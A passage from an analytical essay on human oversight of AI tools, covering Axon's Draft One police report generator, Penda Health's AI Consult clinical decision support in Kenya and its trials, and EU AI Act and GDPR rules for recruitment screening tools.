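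In another of their analyses, which gives less weight to the longest reports, the estimated saving was about 2 per cent, with a plausible range from 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent saving that Axon's publicity quoted from an officer whose department was testing the product. Draft One may still speed up writing the narrative, but officers also have to enter details of every witness and every piece of evidence, which the model does not do.

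Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial of the software because it didn't save as much time as they had hoped. EFF reports that the deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the savings. The tool requires that review, so the department lost its main reason to buy it. In Heber City, officers claimed that the software cut writing time by more than half. A supervisor who hears such a claim should probably check how much of the saving comes from officers not reading the drafts.

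The best independent evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment that Adams and other researchers reported in 2026. They asked 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of about 22 years, to rate 80 reports without knowing which involved AI. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The supervisors rated overall quality about the same but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

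I'd treat that difference as a warning sign, not a measured error rate. The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed rather than counting mistakes against the footage. The result (*p* = 0.038) is also modest for a study that examined several qualities at once. All six separate ratings favoured the reports written without AI, but the same people gave all six, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

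Supervisors are a second check on the officer, and the study's findings about them are more worrying. They did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated those reports less complete, as one would expect from a model that works only from a transcript, yet they approved about 22 per cent of reports both with and without AI. The ACLU takes the low accuracy ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled, but the supervisors' doubts protected nobody, because they didn't lead them to send back more of the AI-assisted reports.

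Axon's own research is more favourable. In a blind study, Axon had 24 outside experts read 120 narratives, ten each, with two readers per narrative. Adams and colleagues summarise its findings as better terminology and coherence, with similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and call for independent verification. Axon (2024) also reports no statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words, though this doesn't rule out a difference too small for the study to detect. The ACLU (2024) points to research showing that speech recognition is much less accurate for African American Vernacular English, and any transcription errors reach the model as fact.

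None of these studies measured what share of the model's errors the officers caught. Measuring this would require the model's original, unedited drafts.

### Keeping the first draft

EFF gives the example of a report containing the words "the subject made a threatening gesture". If the officer wrote them, she is describing something she saw, but if the model did, it inferred the gesture from speech alone and she left it in. A defence lawyer would want to ask very different questions in each case. When EFF investigated in July 2025, the only way to find out who wrote the words was to ask the officer, because Draft One didn't keep its first draft.

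Axon deliberately designed the tool not to keep its drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF found, an Axon product manager explained that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to an officer's own revisions in a word processor, which nobody expects the officer to save. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* includes Axon's response to the investigation, which stated that officers remain fully responsible for the content and that police have long kept only the final, approved report.

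Draft One differs from a word processor, in which an officer revises her own sentences. It writes the first version of the report, so her changes are the best evidence that she reviewed it. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) on a data-sharing programme describes using a language model to compare drafts with submitted reports and keeping summaries of the edits to improve the product. Axon could therefore study what officers corrected, but a defence lawyer with a single disputed report could not.

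Some departments also had trouble finding out where they had used the tool. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for. EFF also concluded that Axon's software couldn't export a list of officers who used Draft One, but this seems to have been out of date. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), from two months earlier, already described usage reports, though a list of users doesn't show what any of them changed in the drafts.

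The 2026 guide describes a new setting, planned for December 2025, that retains the original draft. It is off by default, and Axon presents it as a response to new legislation. California's SB 524, passed in 2025, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, it also requires the officer to sign the report to verify its accuracy, and it requires an audit trail of who used AI. *SB 524*, by the law firm LCW (2025), adds that every page must name the program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists the source of the bill as the state's public defenders, whose clients have the most to gain from the drafts. Under a late amendment, the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement, which presumably makes it harder to accuse her of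 changing her story.

Utah's law is weaker. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on reports written with it. The author must also certify that she has checked the report for accuracy, but the law doesn't require the draft to be kept, so nobody can compare her statement with what she did.

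Even a saved draft leaves some doubt about who wrote what. The California Legislature defines a first draft as text produced solely by AI. In Axon's Draft One, that text can include details the officer dictated beforehand, and Axon doesn't store the dictation. If the officer dictated a detail such as a threatening gesture, it would look like the model's invention in the saved draft. If the final report matches the draft word for word, it's also unclear whether the officer checked every line and found nothing wrong or signed it without reading it.

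### Whether the officer is a moral crumple zone

Axon's reply makes the officer answerable for everything in the report. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a similar arrangement, in which people tend to blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot switched off without warning and the pilots had to take over a plane whose behaviour they didn't understand.

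An officer with a draft report is in a much better position than those pilots. She has time, she can change any word, and she can throw the draft away. If she heard the woman say there had been no threats and then signed a report stating the opposite, it is fair to blame her.

A department can change its settings in ways that make the blame less fair. By default, officers can draft only from recordings assigned to them, but a department can let them use any recording they have permission to access. Suppose a colleague interviewed the woman, and the officer writing the report wasn't in the room. If the officer's role also prevents her from playing the recording, she can't discover that the threat is false. She can delete the sentence but has no reason to, and she is the one who signs the report and testifies. Elish's idea fits this officer well, and the report doesn't name the people who chose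 the settings.

An officer signs to say that the report matches her recollection, but she may read the draft before she has written down anything of her own. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* explains that the ACLU wants officers to record what they remember before an AI account contaminates it. If the draft has altered her memory, she could check the report honestly and still miss an error. Approval fatigue may also make her less attentive, though none of the Draft One studies tested for it.

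EFF worries that an officer who lies in a report could blame the lie on the model. She may have a motive to lie, since reports often describe the officer's own conduct, including any force she used. Without the model's first draft, it is hard to disprove a false claim that the model made an error, and an honest officer can't prove a true one. Either way, the person the report accuses has more at stake than the officer. Adams and colleagues cite the law professor Andrew Ferguson's concern that AI-assisted reports could have too much influence on plea bargains, particularly for minor offences. A defendant who pleads guilty may never get to question the officer about the report.

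### Whether police should use such a tool at all

An officer can reject a draft, but she doesn't decide whether her department should use Draft One. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, in effect made that decision. In a memo that EFF quotes, they said they would not accept AI-assisted narratives for now, though they hoped the technology would become reliable enough. Their refusal was effectively binding, since police have little use for a report that prosecutors won't accept. Because the prosecutors also don't run the police project, this is a clear case of ethical oversight, even though their main objection was reliability.

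Other prosecutors have played a smaller role. Police in Fresno, California, limited a pilot to misdemeanour reports and consulted the district attorney's office about training. The district attorney in Santa Clara County suggested that each report disclose the use of Draft One, but police in Campbell, a city in the county, began using the tool before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

Legislators in California and Utah chose to regulate the practice without banning it. The author of California's SB 524 said the bill would not impair police agencies' ability to use AI, and the Standard-Examiner reported that Utah's law would still permit tools such as Draft One. The ACLU opposes letting officers use AI to draft reports, and EFF has called SB 524 a good first step while suggesting that prohibition may be necessary. Neither group can stop a department from buying the product, so where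 no prosecutor or legislature steps in, the department largely decides for itself. It may not welcome public attention. After a public records request about AI-generated reports, an administrator in Frederick wrote to Axon: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

Some objections would remain even if every draft were accurate. Ferguson argues that the tedium of paperwork discourages officers from making unnecessary arrests, so a tool that removes it could lead to more of them. A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that many officers were copying and pasting their narratives well before AI, which may have already weakened that restraint. An officer checking her own report could not see the effect, because it would show up only in arrest figures. Axon blocks drafts of arrest reports by default, which reduces the risk somewhat,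 but a department can change that setting.

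## Clinicians who receive a model's advice

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a model to check what clinicians write, whereas police officers who use Draft One check what a model has written. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year in practice, see most of Penda's patients. As they type, Penda's tool AI Consult sends their notes, without names or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes and gaps.

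WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which Njeri says she would have missed without the alert.

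### How the warnings work

AI Consult runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another. A green tick means the model found nothing wrong. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing. She can then carry on as before or change her decision, in which case the model checks the new version.

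Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much this design depends on timing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By that point, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them.

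### Who is overseeing whom

The model reviews the clinician's work, but it can't order a test or block a prescription, so she remains the human in the loop for every decision about the patient. She judges the model's advice and can reject it. One Penda clinician complained that the model gave red warnings about injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician is plainly right to overrule the model in such a case.

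However, the clinician can overrule only the warnings she receives. If the model misses a mistake, it shows a green tick, which may wrongly reassure her. Korom and colleagues asked independent physicians to look for errors in a sample of visits, and compared their findings with the last colour the model had shown.

| Last colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---:|---:|
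| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative about diagnosis and treatment, but physicians judged that a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour.

Penda's clinical quality team oversees both the clinicians and the model. It can see the notes, the model's outputs and the final record for more than 8,000 checks a day, and it can rewrite the instructions that determine what triggers a red warning. The team's main measure is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final rating of any part was still red. A clinician who rightly rejects bad advice raises this rate just as one who never reads the advice does, so it is a good guide to clinicians' performance only to the extent that the model is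 right.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model logged its warnings without showing them. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

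A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They found that in the main period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16.0 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. These are large improvements for a cheap tool, but treatment errors remained common.

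The physicians judged care from records alone, which may make the tool look more effective than it is. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for their colleagues. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The largest fall, 31.8 per cent, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where longer notes would help most. Two physicians who read the same record also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

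Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39 per cent of them. Among those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8 per cent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those treated by clinicians without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent).

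### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

During the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use AI Consult but did little else to encourage them. At the start, those with the tool left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others. It also told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7 per cent.

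The improvement can't be attributed to coaching alone, because Penda also fixed the tool over the same weeks and the study can't separate the two effects. Responses had slowed when many clinicians were working at once, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also rewrote instructions that had produced unhelpful warnings, such as requests for tests that its clinics don't offer.

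Clinicians with the tool also received fewer warnings over time. The share of their visits in which the model's first verdict on any part was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid a warning.

Two patients in Penda's safety reports died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access to AI Consult in the first month. The model issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but warnings weren't reliably visible then, and Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician didn't have the tool. The model, running silently in the background, had logged red warnings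 about the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings.

### The later trial of patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, another trial at Penda began enrolling patients, this time with their health as the main measure. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Six family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. Failures included missed diagnoses, unplanned emergency care and death.

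Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. WEMU reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures but does not mention that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

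There is a good reason for the adjustment, even though reversing the direction of a result looks suspicious. The groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If patients at the first clinic tended to be sicker, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The learning that Korom and colleagues reported could also have narrowed the gap between clinicians with and without the tool. If the new random assignment mixed the earlier groups, some clinicians assigned to work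 without the tool had been using it until a few days before the trial.

In a primary care trial, physicians gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had an AI support tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, but the trial found no clear improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

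The trial also has the best evidence on how clinicians respond to the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases of full compliance, clinicians departed from the advice without good reason in at least 521 of the other 805.

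Clinicians can overrule the model so that they can protect patients from bad advice, but at Penda they seem mostly to have overruled good advice. The panel may have judged them a little too harshly, because it had only the records, while the clinicians had met the patients and knew, for instance, who couldn't afford a test.

### What physicians do with wrong advice

Because so few of Penda's warnings were harmful, the Kenyan studies show little about how clinicians respond when the model is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The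 researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the physicians.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed advice also did worse on first-choice diagnoses, by an adjusted 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

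The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and the advice was sound in three of them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Twenty hours of training did not prevent this automation bias, which the radiologists in the mammogram experiment also showed.

Every physician in this trial had access to a model's advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan that included physicians without a model. Among the 58 who finished, those who could consult a model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they presumably ignored or rejected some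 good advice, as Penda's clinicians did.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three different models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two aids helped.

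That traffic light rates the model's advice, whereas the one in AI Consult rates the clinician's notes. A Penda clinician gets no sign that a red warning is doubtful. Adding one might help her reject mistaken warnings, though the checking models could make the same mistake as the model that gave the advice and mark bad advice as safe.

Penda's design may already offer some protection, because its clinicians write down their own diagnosis before the model comments on it and can then compare the two. The physicians in Pakistan could read the recommendation before making up their minds. They also received flawed advice in half of their cases, a far higher rate than Penda's panel found.

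### When advice does more harm than good

Advice can reduce clinicians' errors on average but make clinicians less accurate in cases where the model is wrong. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong and how much the resulting errors matter. In an invented example, clinicians correctly diagnose 70 per cent of patients when working alone, 80 per cent when given good advice, and 40 per cent when given bad advice.

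If the advice is bad for 100 of every 1,000 patients, the clinicians correctly diagnose 720 of the 900 patients for whom the advice is good and 40 of the other 100. The total of 760 is 60 more than they would diagnose correctly without the tool. If the advice is bad for 250 patients, the total is 600 plus 100, or 700, the same as without the tool. If it is bad for 300, the total falls to 680, and patients would be better off without the tool.

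In general, let *q* be the share of cases with bad advice, *b* the gain in accuracy from good advice and *h* the loss from bad advice. The net effect is

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*,

which turns negative when *q* is greater than *b* / (*b* + *h*). With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 30, the threshold is 25 per cent.

This calculation treats every wrong diagnosis as equally serious. At the 10 per cent rate, good advice prevents 90 errors and bad advice causes 30. If the errors the model causes are on average more than three times as harmful as those it prevents, it does net harm even though it reduces the number of errors. That could happen if its advice mostly corrected minor omissions but occasionally dissuaded a clinician from sending a patient to hospital.

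A tool that improves diagnosis on average can also make it worse for one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are pregnant and that 40 of the 100 pieces of bad advice concern them. Among the pregnant patients, good advice then adds 6 correct diagnoses and bad advice removes 12, so they would be better off without the tool. The other 900 patients gain 66, which keeps the overall gain at 60. Penda has some reason to check for this. One clinician asked for updated guidelines on pregnant patients, and in one safety report the model failed to suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

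Pressing clinicians to follow a model's advice can make them more accurate when the advice is good and less accurate when it is bad. Suppose that coaching raises their accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent with good advice, but lowers it from 40 to 20 per cent with bad advice because they no longer question the model's answers. If 100 of 1,000 patients receive bad advice, clinicians now diagnose 785 patients correctly instead of 760. Among those 100 patients, however, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 40 to 20. A manager who tracked only the left-in-red rate would not see this decline.

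Penda's own figures suggest that its red warnings do more good than harm by a wide margin. The panel rated 918 of the 1,000 red warnings appropriate and 42 inappropriate. If clinicians follow both kinds equally often, each inappropriate warning would have to do about 22 times as much harm as an appropriate one does good to cancel out the benefit. This calculation covers only red warnings, so it leaves out any harm from misplaced green ticks.

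### What the ethics committee approved

Penda introduced AI Consult as part of its own quality improvement work, then studied the rollout with OpenAI. Amref Health Africa's Ethical and Scientific Review Committee approved the study, as did Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. The national science commission issued a research licence.

The committee decided that patients didn't need to give separate consent because the research used routine data and didn't change the care they would receive during the rollout. Patients had already received Penda's general consent form, which covered follow-up calls and the use of data for research with identifiers removed. In about 22 per cent of otherwise eligible visits, patients had not agreed to this form, and the researchers left those visits out. AI Consult apparently still reviewed the notes from those visits, since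 it was built to review every visit.

The same committee approved the later trial, in which patients had more say. Research assistants told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians and asked for their written consent before they saw the clinician. Parents or guardians consented for children, and those aged 12 to 18 also had to agree. In all, 322 eligible people declined. The clinical officers also gave written consent.

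Safety monitoring was also more independent. Researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend that the researchers change, suspend or end the trial. Its recommendations were not binding, though a sponsor would find them hard to ignore. The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

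One authority stayed out. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope.

### When the research ends

Robert Korom of Penda told Time that the 2025 findings had changed the standard of care Penda expects, and that it probably wouldn't want clinicians to work entirely without the tool. Once a tool becomes routine, the research protections end. Nobody asks patients for consent to a trial, the safety board has no trial to stop, and research assistants no longer phone every patient. Unless a ministry or county steps in, follow-up review falls to Penda's quality team. This is human oversight, but the team works for the organisation that runs the tool, so it isn't independent enough for its review to count as ethical oversight.

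The loss of the phone calls matters because a clinic that waits for reports will probably miss a good deal of harm. In the 2025 study, Penda relied on staff to report safety concerns and received 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits. The later trial actively followed up its patients and recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths among fewer than 10,000 patients. The two systems counted different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

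Approval can also go out of date when Penda changes the tool. AI Consult can run on any general model, and the trial tested it with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, though some will be new, and even a small change to the instructions can alter which problems trigger a red warning. Penda could run a new version in the background alongside the old one and ask outside physicians to rate a sample of its warnings before clinicians see them. An ethics committee could make this check a condition of approval.

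Some effects would take longer to appear than either study lasted. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on a model may lose skills, but a trial with 14 days of follow-up can't detect that loss. If Penda gives AI Consult to all its clinicians, it will no longer have a comparison group to show whether they still diagnose as well without the tool.

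## Recruiters who review a model's recommendations under EU law

Employers in the European Union will have less freedom than Penda, which mostly set its own rules for how clinicians would use AI Consult. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk and specifies what the people who oversee it must be able to do.

Suppose a private furniture company in Turin advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 400 applications. It uses a software firm's screening tool, which relies on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The tool extracts the main facts from each CV and from the job description and turns both into lists of numbers. It scores each applicant by how closely the lists match, or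 uses a language model to generate a recommendation, then ranks everyone and produces a shortlist. In this example, the shortlist has 20 names, and a recruiter chooses five to interview.

The software firm is the provider and the furniture company is the deployer. The software firm must ensure that the finished tool meets the Act's requirements, although it may know little about how the tool's underlying language model works. Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, warn that these gaps in information also make it harder for the deployer to oversee the tool. If the recruiter instead pasted the CVs into a general chatbot and asked for a ranking, the furniture company might itself become the provider, because the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use.

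### What the provider has to make possible

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which in hiring mainly means the risk of discrimination. The provider can build oversight measures into the tool or tell the deployer which ones to put in place. The overseer should be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

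| What Article 14 asks for | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the tool handles career breaks badly, and would notice if it stopped shortlisting anyone over 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she will tend to agree with the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 82 predicts good work or only measures similarity to the advert |
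| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | She can interview the applicant in 180th place |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the tool before it sends out rejections |

The Act requires only awareness of automation bias. An on-screen warning might meet this requirement, but a recruiter could read it every morning and still agree with the ranking. The EDPS cites research in which people relied less on a machine after training that exposed them to its failures. Such training would show recruiters strong applicants whom the tool had ranked near the bottom.

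Help with interpreting a recommendation can also make a reviewer's decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. If the Turin tool gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason for a low score, the recruiter may accept the score because the reason sounds sensible, without checking whether it is true.

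A recruiter's power to override the model's recommendations does little for applicants she never sees. She can swap people within the shortlist, but she has no reason to choose the applicant ranked 180th unless she opens that CV. A provider could help by mixing a few lower-ranked applicants into each shortlist without marking them as lower-ranked.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for hiring, though the EDPS recommends a second reviewer more widely for critical decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's choice or judge the case independently. In Turin, a colleague who chose five applicants without seeing the ranking would be a better check than one who reviewed the recruiter's choices, since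 the ranking could mislead both of them in the same way.

It is also unclear how anyone will check that a provider has complied. Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been told about overtrust and whether there is a stop button. The software firm could tick every box without finding out whether a recruiter would notice a discriminatory shortlist. Testing recruiters would show this, but the firm might have to repeat the test after each update. Langer and colleagues warn that until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

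### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26, the furniture company, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the tool endangers people's fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

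These duties cover some of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Authority gives the recruiter causal power, and competence and training give her part of the knowledge she needs. Article 26 has no specific requirements on time or incentives, and it leaves the company free to organise its own staff. A recruiter who is properly trained and formally allowed to override the model could still accept nearly every shortlist if she has ten minutes for each vacancy and a target for filling posts quickly.

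The EDPS goes further and recommends that overseers have enough time and need not fear consequences when they override a system. They also need criteria for a good decision when the decision calls for discretion. For instance, the company might tell the recruiter to ignore any score that counts a career break against an applicant. The EDPS also suggests that, when time allows, overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. A recruiter can't do that for 400 applicants, but she could do it for a random 30 and compare her ranking with the tool's.

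### When a rejection counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

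The AI Act's duties apply to the Turin tool whether or not a person makes the final choice. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives companies a reason to name someone as the decision-maker. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) named their paper *Humanwashing* after the practice of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They exaggerate when they suggest that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved, because applicants can still, for example, ask for the data that a company holds about them. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will also let people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, even if a person made it.

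The 380 applicants outside the shortlist have the strongest claim under Article 22. If nobody reads their CVs, the tool alone has rejected them, however carefully the recruiter chooses among the other 20. If the company calls this process "human-reviewed" because someone picks the interviewees, that description is true for only one applicant in 20.

The legal position of the shortlisted applicants depends on how much the recruiter contributes to the decision. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. An employer that always interviews the five highest scorers seems to be in a similar position to the lender, though the case was not about hiring.

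The European Data Protection Supervisor proposes that organisations presume a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though its paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. Heavy reliance is hard to establish from agreement alone. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. An auditor would have to look at cases in which the system was wrong to tell whether officers were still using their own judgement.

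### Whether anyone has to approve the tool first

Article 27 is the part of the AI Act closest to ethical review. It requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. Deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authorities of the results.

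An ordinary private employer, such as the furniture company, doesn't have to carry out this assessment for a hiring tool. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or set the terms of life and health insurance. A private hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would probably have to do one, because it provides a public service. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system but apparently not its recruitment tool.

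Even for the deployers it covers, Article 27 is weaker than the review of Penda's trial, which an ethics committee had to approve first. The deployer writes its own assessment and, after notifying the authority, can go ahead without anyone's permission, so Article 27 does not provide ethical oversight. An employer could add such oversight by asking an independent panel to review the assessment and letting it refuse approval.

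The software firm doesn't need outside approval either, because the Act lets providers of hiring systems check their own compliance without an independent certification body. The furniture company will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, since it evaluates people systematically and bases important decisions on the results. The company does this assessment itself too, although it must consult the data protection authority if it can't bring a high risk under control. A private employer can therefore start ranking people without independent approval of the idea, whereas China requires ethics review for some AI projects.

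### Rules that start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 describe the Turin company's future duties but don't bind it until December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the company.

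As adopted in 2024, the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers of language-model tools often replace the underlying model, and it is not obvious when this counts as a significant change.

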